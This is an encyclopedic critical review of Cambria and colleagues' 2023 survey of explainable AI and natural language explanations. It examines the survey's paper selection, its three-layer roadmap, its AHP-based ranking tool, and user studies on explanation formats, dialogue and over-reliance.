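# The 2023 survey of explainable AI and natural language explanations by Cambria, Malandri, Mercorio, Mezzanzanica and Nobani

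## What did the survey set out to show, and which papers did it review?

*A survey on XAI and natural language explanations* (2023) is a review article by Erik Cambria, Lorenzo Malandri, Fabio Mercorio, Mario Mezzanzanica and Navid Nobani, published in *Information Processing and Management* (volume 60, issue 1, article 103111). They reviewed research in explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for making a machine-learning model's behaviour understandable to people, and asked how far those methods could present their explanations in ordinary language. They concluded that only a handful of recent XAI works had either considered natural language explanations as a way to reach end users or built a method that could generate them. They also sorted explanation methods into a three-layer classification and provided a tool for ranking them.

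Cambria and colleagues complained that XAI researchers had worked hard on producing explanations but much less on the "last mile", the form in which an explanation reaches someone without technical training. They describe their article as the first survey to focus on presentation, which is true only in a narrow sense. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) had already treated presentation to the end user as a main aspect of an explanation and included natural language among the formats, though it covered only models that process language.

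### Basic terms

A black box is a model whose inner workings are too complex or too closed for a person to follow. Deep neural networks are the usual example. An engineer can print out every numerical weight in such a network and still not know why it gave a photograph a particular label. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the label on that photograph, while a global explanation describes how the model reaches its outputs in general. Most work on language models has been local. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 46 explain single predictions.

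Explanations come in many formats, including bar charts, heat maps and lists of rules. A natural language explanation uses ordinary sentences, either as fixed text or in a dialogue.

An explanation can be convincing without being true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to its reader. Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022), in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, retell a well-known case in which a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves had apparently learned to look for snow in the picture. If it labelled a photograph "wolf", the explanation "the animal has a long muzzle and a grey coat" would be plausible but unfaithful. "There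 is snow on the ground" would be faithful. Most readers would find that a poor reason, and they need to know that the classifier relies on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a graver example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. The survey's main finding does not depend on that problem, since it concerns whether methods address lay readers or produce sentences at all. For the same reason, it gives little evidence of whether the sentences are faithful.

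### Authors and dates

Cambria, the first-named author, works at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the other four are in Milan. The order of names is a poor guide to who did the work. According to the article's contribution statement, Cambria supervised the work and reviewed and edited the text. Nobani, the corresponding author, worked on the concept, software, analysis and draft, among other tasks. Mercorio worked on the concept, methodology and draft, and also supervised. Malandri and Mezzanzanica also drafted text.

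The journal received the manuscript on 26 January 2022, accepted it on 29 September and put it online on 25 October, although the volume is dated 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the survey describes the field just before fluent, conversational large language models (models trained on very large amounts of text) reached the general public.

### The conversation the authors had in mind

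To show what they wanted from XAI, Cambria and colleagues wrote an imaginary conversation between a user and a system that sorts millions of online job advertisements into standard occupations. The user asks why the system classified an advertisement as "Data engineer", and the system answers that it found the words "Data" and "Architect". When the user asks which word mattered most, the system names "Architect". The user then asks what would happen with a different job title, and the system replies that the class would change to "Data Scientist". This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the outcome to change. The user also asks why the system did not choose "Software Engineer", and it replies that no title containing "architect" had that label in its training data. This is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason one outcome occurred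 rather than another.

The conversation asks for much more than fluent sentences. By the authors' own list, such a system would have to:

- interact with the user directly and dynamically in natural language;
- access the black box, its training data and the surrounding processing pipeline, and probe them without help;
- recognise how much the user knows and adapt to it;
- warn the user about possible abnormalities.

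The authors knew of no method or framework, in academia or in business, that satisfied every point. That judgement is easy to accept for 2022, but it does not show how common each ability was, because a system fails the test if it lacks any one of them. A program that answered "why" questions well but could not inspect its own training data would fail, and so would one that only printed a bar chart. Readers have to turn to the reviewed papers for evidence on the separate abilities.

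### How the authors chose their papers

The authors searched Google Scholar for papers from 2006 to 2021, combining one set of terms for XAI with another for natural language. The XAI terms were "XAI", "Explainable Artificial Intelligence", "IML", "Interpretable Machine Learning", "Interpretable AI" and "Interpretable Artificial Intelligence". The language terms were "text", "verbalization", "Natural Language", "NLG" and "Natural Language Generation", which is the automatic production of readable text from data or other text. The authors expanded their initial terms into these sets by adding keywords from the papers they found.

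They then filtered the papers by publication venue. A journal had to rank in the top two SCImago quartiles for at least one topic related to computer science in the year the paper was published. A conference had to hold an A or B grade in all three of the CORE, LiveSHINE and Microsoft Academic rankings. The authors say they reviewed 70 papers.

Cambria and colleagues do not report how many papers their search returned, how many they discarded at each step, or how many people judged each paper, so another team following their published description could not expect to select the same 70 papers. Danilevsky and colleagues, by comparison, had at least two reviewers classify each of their 50 papers and published the classifications on a website.

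### Seventy papers, seventeen in the table

The article never lists the 70 papers in its corpus. Its main table, which contains most of the evidence, places 17 "selected" papers in the classification, and the authors do not explain how they got from 70 to 17. The reference list has more than 130 entries, including works on philosophy, psychology and decision theory, and does not mark which entries belong to the corpus.

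Some of the 17 papers fit the survey's stated rules badly. One, by Hendricks and colleagues on counterfactual explanations of image classifications, appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The survey's authors may have counted the rank of the parent conference, but they do not say so. Another paper is dated 2022, outside the search window, and four of the survey's five authors wrote it with a colleague. The survey's abstract gives only one example of work that considered natural language for end users, a 2021 tutorial by Bennetot and colleagues. That tutorial is a preprint, so it could not have met the venue thresholds, and it is not in the table.

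The survey's statements about its main finding are hard to reconcile. The abstract says that only a handful of recent XAI works considered or generated natural language explanations, but the body says that the authors reviewed 70 XAI papers "that make use of natural language". The two statements might be consistent if "make use of" covered papers whose output was merely textual, such as rules or highlighted words, which the authors also class as text. But the conclusion describes the 70 as papers that "encompass natural language explanations", which makes that reading unlikely.

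Perhaps "a handful" means few relative to XAI as a whole. The survey cites Vilone and Longo's count of 250 methods proposed between 2016 and 2020 alone, and even 70 papers over sixteen years would be a small share of a field that size. However, the survey does not make this calculation, and its sample could not supply it, because a search that requires words such as "natural language" or "text" cannot show how rare natural language is among papers without those words. The survey better supports a narrower observation, that only two of the 17 mapped papers use a dialogue system, the format that the imagined conversation requires.

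### Models trained on human-written explanations

A larger gap is that the search missed most of the work on explanations written by people. By 2021 researchers in natural language processing had spent several years collecting such explanations and training models to produce similar ones. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found 65 datasets of human explanations, and their table of free-text explanations has 27 entries. The survey's table does include Park and colleagues, who collected explanations for answers to questions about images, and Ehsan and colleagues, who collected explanations of play in an arcade game. Both combine language with something visual. The main omissions are papers that deal only with text, notably e-SNLI, CoS-E and NILE, which do not appear in the reference list.

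In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built a dataset of the same name from about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Choosing that label is a task called natural language inference. Crowd workers wrote a reason for each label. For example, where one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other an adult walking away empty-handed, the reason is that holding a stick takes hands. The researchers then trained neural networks to write such reasons. A network that chose a label and then explained it was 83.96% accurate, against 84.01% without explanations, but only about 35% of its explanations were correct in a hand-checked sample of correctly labelled pairs. When one network wrote the explanation first and a second chose the label from it, accuracy fell to 81.71% and the share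 of correct explanations rose to about 64%. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls the creation of e-SNLI the first significant step towards explainable language inference.

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions, a dataset called CoS-E, and trained a language model to write its own. A second model then used the generated explanations to answer the questions, and accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. On a later version of the test, with five answer choices instead of three, accuracy with the generated explanations was a point below the baseline.

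In *NILE* (2020), Kumar and Talukdar addressed faithfulness directly. They trained three text generators on e-SNLI, one to produce arguments for each of the three labels. Another model takes the three arguments and the sentence pair as input and predicts a label. To check whether the label depended on the arguments, they replaced each one with a random argument for the same label from a different sentence pair. In one configuration, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, as it should if the model was using the content of the arguments. In a version that had not learned to reject mismatched arguments, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, which showed that the content of its explanations had little effect on its answers, even though the explanations looked much the same to a reader.

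The venue filter probably did not exclude these papers, since e-SNLI appeared at NeurIPS and CoS-E at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, both leading conferences. The search terms are a more likely cause. Camburu and colleagues and Rajani and colleagues write of "explanations" and "interpretability" in the body of their papers, but use none of the survey's XAI phrases there. The work was not hard to find in other ways. Danilevsky and colleagues' survey discusses training a language model on human explanations, and Cambria and colleagues describe that survey's website. Choudhary and colleagues, writing in the same year as Cambria and colleagues, gave natural language explanation its own category and listed NILE under it.

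The omission weakens the part of the main finding about generation. "Only a handful" may hold for papers that called themselves XAI and passed the filters, but not for research on generating explanations in general. The 27 free-text entries are datasets rather than methods, so they do not count as 27 missing systems, and several of the systems that did exist performed poorly outside the data they were trained on. More systems would not have meant more faithful explanations either. Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators trained on human explanations as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. The survey's conclusion about its imagined conversation still holds, because e-SNLI, CoS-E and NILE all produce fixed text for a single input, and a user cannot ask any of them a follow-up question.

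## How does the survey classify and rank explanation methods?

Cambria and colleagues call their classification a roadmap. It has three layers, and each uses the output of the one before it. Context definition defines what needs explaining and for whom. Explanation generation produces a raw explanation, often in notation specific to the model. Message generation turns the raw explanation into something a person can read, look at or question.

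One system from the survey's table serves as an example throughout. *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements* (Sokol and Flach, 2018) describes this system, which explains decisions on loan applications. It might tell a rejected applicant that the bank would have accepted the application if the applicant had been a skilled employee instead of an unskilled one. In a companion demonstration, *Glass-Box* (2018), people played loan applicants and questioned the system by voice or typed chat. The last column below follows Sokol and Flach's own description of the system.

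| Layer | Feature | Options in the roadmap | Sokol and Flach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context definition | Goal | Model explanation, outcome explanation, model inspection | Outcome explanation |
| | Audience | End users, developers, decision-makers | End users |
| Explanation generation | Explanator | Decision tree, decision rule, salient mask, feature inspection | Decision tree |
| | Structure | Feature importance, sensitivity analysis, direct answer | Direct answer |
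| | Type | Plain-fact, contrastive, counterfactual | Contrastive and counterfactual |
| Message generation | Presentation | Graphic, image, rule, text, dialogue | Dialogue |

### Context definition

The survey takes its three goals of explanation from earlier work by Guidotti and colleagues. Model explanation means building a simpler, readable model that imitates the black box as a whole. Outcome explanation accounts for a single output. Model inspection shows some of the black box's internal mechanism in pictures or text, without building an imitation.

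Researchers judge an imitation of a model by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original's. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because two classifiers could agree on nearly every photograph of a wolf while one relies on the snow and the other on the muzzle.

Guidotti and colleagues also had a category for models that are transparent by design, which the roadmap leaves out. Sokol and Flach's system arguably belongs there, because a decision tree decides on the loans and the system takes its explanations directly from that tree. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, point out that such explanations are always true to the model. An explanation taken from a model that imitates a neural network is not guaranteed to be true to the network.

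The survey reports that most XAI studies do not specify an audience, and that their explanations almost always suit technical readers. It describes a six-role scheme by Tomsett and colleagues that separates the people who operate a system from the people its decisions affect. The roadmap has only three groups, so a bank clerk and a rejected applicant could both count as end users, although they need different things from an explanation.

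In the loan example, this layer passes on a short brief: explain this one rejection to the applicant.

### Explanation generation

The explanator is the part of the system that produces the raw explanation. One explanator, the decision tree, reaches an output through branching conditions, while a decision rule states the conditions that lead to an output. A salient mask covers parts of an image so that the parts the model used stand out. The survey lists feature inspection as a fourth explanator but does not define it.

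*Glass-Box* compares the leaves, or end points, of the decision tree. It describes each leaf by the conditions on the path to it, then measures how much an applicant's details would have to change to reach a leaf with the opposite outcome. The nearest such leaf gives the shortest explanation. That leaf may be on a distant branch, because two far-apart paths can differ in only one condition that matters to this applicant.

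The structure of an explanation is its general form, which can be feature importance, sensitivity analysis or a direct answer. Feature importance lists features with their contributions to the result. Sensitivity analysis shows how the output changes when someone changes the input or the model's internal parameters. A direct answer responds to a question such as "why?" or "what happens if?". Cambria and colleagues say the first two are limited cases of the third, but they list them separately because researchers use them separately. A list of important features answers the question of which features mattered, but they add that it cannot show why something happened.

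The third feature, type, depends on the question. A plain-fact question asks why an object has some property, and a complete answer lists the whole chain of causes. For contrastive questions, which add an alternative outcome, the survey borrows formal terms from a thesis by Robeer:

- The contrast class F is the set of all possible outcomes in the context.
- The fact f is the outcome that occurred, so f ∈ F.
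- The foil g is any other member of the class, so g ∈ F \ {f}.

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) gives the example of a program that labels a photograph "crow". F is the set of animals the program can name, f is "crow" and g might be "magpie". Someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" already knows that the animal is a bird. A useful answer mentions a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring, and leaves out the beak and feathers, which both birds have. It is also much shorter than a full list of causes.

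Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of contrastive question:

- **P-contrast** compares two properties of one object. Why did the program label this photograph "crow" rather than "magpie"?
- **O-contrast** compares two objects. Why did the bank's model reject this applicant while it accepted that one?
- **T-contrast** compares one object at two times. Why did a classifier file advertisements for a "test analyst" under "Systems Analysts" last year, but not now?

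The survey's definition of T-contrast has a misprint that gives the time t twice, where Miller has t and t′. Miller also notes that the foil in a P-contrast is hypothetical, whereas in the other two kinds both events happened.

A counterfactual explanation can also answer a contrastive question. In the loan example, it gives a change that would reverse the decision, and because there are only two possible decisions, it also explains why the model's output was "reject" rather than "accept". Sokol and Flach write that with more than two outcomes, the user would have to name the foil, or the system could use the second most likely outcome as the foil or give one explanation for each alternative.

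The second layer passes on a raw result. For the rejected applicant, this is a changed value for one feature (employment) and the resulting new outcome.

### Message generation

The survey's table lists five forms of presentation: graphics, images, rules, text and dialogue. Rules appear twice in the roadmap, as an explanator and as a form of presentation.

The survey distinguishes two kinds of natural language generation (NLG). Template-based NLG inserts results into prewritten sentences, which is easy to control but can sound stilted. End-to-end NLG uses a model trained on a large collection of data paired with human-written text. It can write more freely, so it can also include something that the raw explanation does not contain. Since then, researchers have also used large language models for this step. A November 2025 notice on HERCOLE Lab's *Large Language Models* page announced a survey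 of systems in which such a model puts another method's explanation into words rather than devising the explanation itself.

The networks trained on e-SNLI's human-written reasons do not fit this scheme well because they write a reason directly, without a separate explanator whose output a reader could check against the sentence.

Dialogue is also hard to fit into the scheme, because the roadmap runs in one direction and a conversation goes back and forth. A Glass-Box user who asks "Why?" gets the shortest counterfactual. The user can also rule out a particular feature by asking "Why despite?", require one with "Why given?", or propose the change with "What if?" Sokol and Flach explain that the system turns each request into a new constraint on the search, so the message layer sends instructions back to the layer that generates explanations.

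### How the ranking works

The survey's second contribution is a tool that ranks papers for a particular reader. It treats the columns of the main table as criteria and the 17 mapped papers as options. It weights the criteria using the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), in which people compare criteria two at a time. T. L. Saaty developed the method in the early 1970s, and R. W. Saaty (1987) explains it in full in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*.

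The user rates each pair on a scale where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. The answers go into a matrix in which a_ij is the importance of criterion i relative to criterion j. The matrix is reciprocal (a_ji = 1/a_ij), so if A is four times as important as B, then B is a quarter as important as A. Comparing the 21 options in the roadmap directly would take 210 judgements, but the hierarchy reduces this to 35 by having the user compare layers, then features within a layer, then options within a feature.

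The judgements are consistent if a_ij = a_ik × a_kj for every three criteria. In the survey's example, A is 3 times as important as B, and B is 2 times as important as C, so a consistent user must rate A as 6 times as important as C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows. The principal eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. Here the weights are 0.667 for A, 0.222 for B and 0.111 for C. Multiplying the first row by them gives 0.667 + 0.667 + 0.667, which is three times A's weight, so λ_max is 3. In a consistent matrix λ_max equals n, the number of criteria, and inconsistency makes it larger.

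Suppose the user instead rates A as 3 times as important as C. The weights become about 0.594, 0.249 and 0.157, and λ_max rises to 3.054. Saaty defines the consistency index as (λ_max − n)/(n − 1), which is 0.027 here. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for random three-by-three matrices, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.05. This is within the usual limit of 0.10, so the user can keep the judgements. With a rating of 2, the ratio would be about 0.12, and the user should reconsider them.

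The survey says that researchers have "proved" that inconsistency up to 10% is tolerable, but Saaty argues for this limit as a rule of thumb. His reasoning is that people need to hold some inconsistent judgements in order to learn, but inconsistency should matter about ten times less than consistency. The ratio checks only whether a user's judgements agree with each other, so a user can be perfectly consistent about the wrong criteria.

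The tool ranks the papers by multiplying the weights down the hierarchy and adding up each paper's share under every criterion. The tool, not the user, compares the papers by converting the entries in the table to the same scale, though the article does not detail the conversion.

AHP assumes that criteria at the same level do not depend on one another, but the roadmap's categories overlap. A user who likes rules can give weight to them both as an explanator and as a presentation, so a rule-based method may get credit for them twice. The survey mentions a related method, the Analytic Network Process, that allows for dependence between criteria.

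Adding an option can also reverse the order of the existing ones. In one of Saaty's examples, an investor prefers tax-free bonds to securities by 0.54 to 0.46. When the investor adds savings accounts to the list, securities lead with 0.36, savings accounts get 0.34 and bonds fall to last with 0.30. The survey invites users to add papers, so one new entry could reverse the order of two older ones. Saaty describes an alternative that scores each option against a fixed standard, which prevents such reversals and would have suited this tool better.

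### The sample ranking

In the survey's example ranking, a user gives the explanation and presentation layers 44% of the weight each and context 11%. A dialogue system counts for 24.4% of the whole decision, which is more than half of the presentation layer's weight. Feature importance counts for 16% and text for 11.1%. Sokol and Flach's paper ranks first with 14.3% of the total score across the 17 papers, compared with the 5.9% each would get in an equal split.

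Cambria and colleagues explain the result clearly, which is an advantage of the method. Of the two dialogue papers, Sokol and Flach's ranks above the one by Core and colleagues because it also uses a decision tree. However, that tree is the model that makes the decisions, so a reader who needs to explain a neural network could not use the system as it stands. Sokol and Flach also dispute that trees are self-explanatory, since a large tree may justify a decision with a very long list of conditions.

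The table records whether each paper applies a feature, only mentions it, or does neither, but not how well the feature works. It has columns for benchmarks and user evaluation, but the sample ranking gives all its weight, apart from rounding, to the three layers. Sokol and Flach's paper ranked first even though they were still planning their user studies.

### Three simulated cases

The survey then presents three imaginary researchers with different needs. The first wants to classify hand movements from muscle signals, using data that include images, and to explain single results to end users. The explanations should answer both plain-fact and contrastive questions through rules or images, though a conversation would also do. The tool ranks BayLIME first. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) present it in *BayLIME* as an extension of LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions,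 and report that it has higher fidelity and gives more consistent explanations when run repeatedly. The tool's ranking cannot reflect these advantages, because the table shows only whether a paper used a metric, not the result.

The second researcher classifies job vacancies and must explain the classification to decision-makers, preferably with trees and rules. Two papers rank highest for this case. One, *Combining Visualization and Verbalization for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hohman, Srinivasan and Drucker, 2019), describes TeleGam, a prototype that combines charts with text to explain models such as generalized additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input feature.

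The other is ContrXT, a tool that four of the survey's five authors built with a colleague (Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, 2022). It is designed to answer T-contrast questions about a text classifier before and after retraining. It fits a decision tree to each version, converts the trees into diagrams of yes-or-no conditions, and computes which paths to a class have appeared or disappeared. It then inserts the results into predefined sentences, which makes it a template-based system.

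In *Contrastive Explanations of Text Classifiers as a Service*, Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues (2022), from the same group, demonstrate ContrXT on job advertisements. They show that a retrained classifier had started to use "data scientist" as a sign of the class "Systems Analysts" and had stopped using "test analyst". In a test with 15 people, participants picked the statements that matched ContrXT's sentences with 89% accuracy, which shows that they understood the sentences. How accurately the sentences describe the classifier depends on the fitted trees, whose fidelity scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 on a benchmark of newsgroup posts.

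ContrXT is a reasonable suggestion for the second case, at least if the researcher has two versions of a classifier to compare. But the authors defined the researcher's needs, set the weights and filled in the table, and the case closely resembles an application they had already built. ContrXT's high rank is therefore weak evidence that it would help anyone else.

The third researcher is a developer who wants to check a model for fairness using tabular data on loans. According to the survey, the first three suggestions are the same as in the second case because both researchers ask for trees and rules. These suggestions include ContrXT, which does not work on tabular data. Malandri and colleagues state this limit in their demonstration paper, and it also appears on ContrXT's PyPI download page. The fourth suggestion is *Verbalization* (2016), by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, which is about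 robots that describe the routes they have taken.

These suggestions are poor because the table has no column for the type of data a method accepts. The survey says the robot paper ranks lower in the second case because its method is not designed for text classification, but the tool has no criterion for this, so the difference in rank must come from other weights.

Cambria and colleagues conclude from the cases that the ranking "accurately reflects the preferences of researchers". This result was almost guaranteed because the tool calculates the ranking from those preferences. No real researchers took part, and the authors did not compare the tool with another way of choosing a method, such as filtering the table by hand. A simple filter for methods that accept tabular data would have removed ContrXT from the third list.

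Multi-criteria methods can also use measured performance. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a system that scores several explanations of the same prediction on evaluation metrics, then combines them into one, giving more weight to those that score better. This task is easier than the survey's because all the explanations are for one model and one input. The 17 papers explain different kinds of model to different audiences, so ranking them by performance would require test results that are comparable across all those settings.

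## Does the evidence support the survey's claims about what makes an explanation useful?

The evidence supports some of the benefits that Cambria and colleagues claim for natural language. People often prefer it to graphics, and a good conversation can help them understand an explanation. Whether it improves their decisions depends on the task. In two recent experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

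Most of the claims come early in the survey and rest on other researchers' work. The authors write that ordinary language reaches a wider audience than technical formats, is more efficient, improves decisions under uncertainty, and makes people more willing to trust and accept an explanation. They expect these benefits when systems move from fixed messages to dialogue. They also believe that an explanation should suit its listener in content and form.

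The survey also draws on Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation. According to the review, people pick the best explanation by how useful and relevant it is to them, rather than by how probable it is. This describes how people judge explanations, though, and people can find a false explanation useful.

A reader may like an explanation, trust it, understand it or make better decisions with it. A study that measures one of these outcomes gives little evidence about the others.

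### The studies that the survey cites

The survey cites Sokol and Flach for its claim about the wider audience. They argued that their loan system would feel natural to lay people, but they had not yet run their user studies.

The claim about uncertainty has better support. In *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) had 442 people play an online game about where to send an ice-cream seller. Players saw weather forecasts as graphs, text or both, then chose a location and stated their confidence. Confident choices won more money if the weather was good and lost money if it was not.

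| Format | Average winnings | Average confidence | Average winnings, women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 81.15 | 78.5% | 60.83 |
| Text | 101.33 | 66% | 113.86 |
| Both | 117.51 | 83.7% | 118.41 |

Players who had only text won more than players who had only graphs, although they felt less sure of themselves. But across all players, the paper reports a significance test only for the advantage of text and graphs together over graphs alone (p = 0.03), so it supports adding text to a graph more firmly than replacing the graph. The gain came largely from women, while men scored about the same with every format. Yet the paper also says that gender did not contribute to players' scores, so the difference between women and men needs a repeat study.

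The larger problem is that the text did not explain a model. One version turned a 30% chance of rain into "rain being possible - less likely than not", and another imitated television forecasters with "Mainly dry with sunny spells". Both describe the forecast without giving a reason for it.

To support its claim about efficiency, the survey cites *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, by Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017). They studied fuzzy rule-based systems, in which categories can apply partially, so a leaf may be partly "long" and partly "medium". In a web survey about classifying leaves, people understood the system's decisions more easily when they also had a written explanation of how the rules had produced them. This is evidence about comprehension. An expert wrote the explanations by hand, so the study did not test whether a program could write text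 that good.

The survey cites *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) for the narrower claim that text is more insightful than visual methods in specific cases. Park and colleagues built a system that answers a question about a photograph, writes a reason and highlights part of the picture. In one of their examples, the question is whether the weather is cloudy, and the text works better because it mentions a clear blue sky, while a few highlighted patches of sky explain little. In another, the question is whether a surfer is leaning forward. The system writes "because he is riding a wave", which is correct but unhelpful, and the highlighting works better because it shows the lean at once.

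Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly, without showing them its answer. On questions about photographs, people guessed right 57.5% of the time with no explanation, 61.5% with explanations from a text-only version of the system, and 70.0% with text and highlighting together. When the system had to name the activity in a photograph, the figures were 51.5%, 76.5% and 80.5%. These results show that explanations can help people judge a model, but not that text helps more than pictures, because nobody saw the highlighting alone.

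The survey's claims about trust and acceptance have the weakest support. It cites a review of chatbots' social characteristics and an experiment, *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020). In the experiment, 128 people used a simulated social network where their own profile received one "like" while the other profiles averaged four. Half then talked to Rose, an animated chatbot that sympathised with them, and the other half answered the same questions in a form that only thanked them. The group that talked to Rose reported a slightly better mood, 3.77 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

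The experiment did not measure trust, and Rose did not explain a model. Participants mostly picked their replies from menus, which De Gennaro and colleagues chose partly because earlier research had found that conversational errors reduce people's trust in such agents. That gives designers of the survey's ideal dialogue system more reason for caution than encouragement.

### Tests of conversation

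More direct tests appeared in 2023, including one by the survey's Milan authors. In *ConvXAI*, Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues (2023) built a dialogue interface that works with any black-box explainer and lets users ask for clarification. They tested it with 45 people in three groups that differed in job function and use of technology. All three groups preferred text to graphics, and the clarifications made the original explanations more useful. The groups also perceived the explanations differently, which fits the claim that explanations should suit the listener. The clear preference for text is not evidence that anyone made better decisions.

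In *ConvXAI*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe an unrelated system with the same name, which helps researchers revise their abstracts. Most of its 13 users found the chat more useful than an interface that offered explanations in collapsible panels. Eight of them returned for a second writing task, in which both tools improved the writing according to the system's own scores, but those scores did not agree with a human evaluator's.

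The best evidence for dialogue comes from *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), which measured comprehension as well as opinion. Its 120 participants looked at visual explanations that marked which parts of an image a neural network had relied on. Three networks had labelled the same five images identically, so participants had only these explanations to help them choose the network that would be most accurate on new images. Half of the participants then discussed an example in a text chat with a human expert, whom they believed to be an AI system. The other half spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations, and then everyone repeated the test.

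With pictures from LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% after a conversation and from 37% to 40% after reading. With Grad-CAM, a method that produces heat maps, it rose from 82% to 92% after a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after reading. The conversation group also reported better understanding, more trust in the explanation method and more willingness to use it. Many of their questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works, and a fixed text could not easily have anticipated which of these each person didn't know.

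These results show what a knowledgeable and honest explainer can achieve, but not that software can do the same. Zhang and colleagues also chose images for which the better networks had the more sensible explanations, because they wanted to test whether people could read an informative explanation. Trust was therefore reasonable in their experiment, and participants never had to notice a misleading explanation.

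### Over-reliance

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used software instead of human experts and included cases where the AI was wrong. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that brought up the participant's own reasons, or a chatbot running on the large language model (LLM) GPT-4.

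| Group | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot with participant's reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| LLM chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, but none produced a significant gain in accuracy. The scripted chatbot helped people who had started with a wrong answer, who switched to the AI's correct advice 60% of the time, compared with 35% in the advice-only group. But people given explanations also gave up correct answers more often, especially with the LLM chatbot. The LLM chatbot group also did worst on a measure of whether participants knew which features mattered most to the AI, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study,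 compared with 22 for the advice-only group.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved people's understanding of the AI, but the paper's own test did not support that hypothesis. The researchers suspect that explanations give people an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which they believe they understand the system better than they do. Conversation cannot be the only cause, because the dashboard had much the same effect.

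Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern with fixed text. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they led people to rely more on the predictions, both right and wrong. The researchers had expected persuasive text to lower accuracy, but their main analysis did not confirm this. Exploratory analyses suggested that persuasive text may slow people down and make it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

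GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. More accurate predictions would make reliance less harmful, but they would not help people notice the remaining errors.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a strong result in the other direction. It tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%. Adding explanations from human experts raised the score to only 55.5%, but adding explanations from an LLM raised it to 72.5%, which was also better than the AI alone. With the LLM's explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

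The difference is probably that an LSAT question contains what readers need to find mistakes in a written argument about it, whereas a loan application does not reveal whether the applicant will repay. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, divides attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. The LLM's arguments about the LSAT may have worked in the first way.

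If so, the explanations could help without being faithful, since readers were checking them against the question rather than the model. But a rejected loan applicant needs to know what actually decided the case.

### Faithfulness and the word "senior"

Preferences, trust ratings and decision scores cannot show whether an explanation gave the model's real reasons. Park and colleagues' system, for example, chooses an answer first, and a separate component then writes a reason for it. When the system wrongly labels an activity as "vacuuming", it points to a vacuum-like object and writes a reason for "vacuuming". The reason matches the answer, but this does not show that the system chose the answer for that reason.

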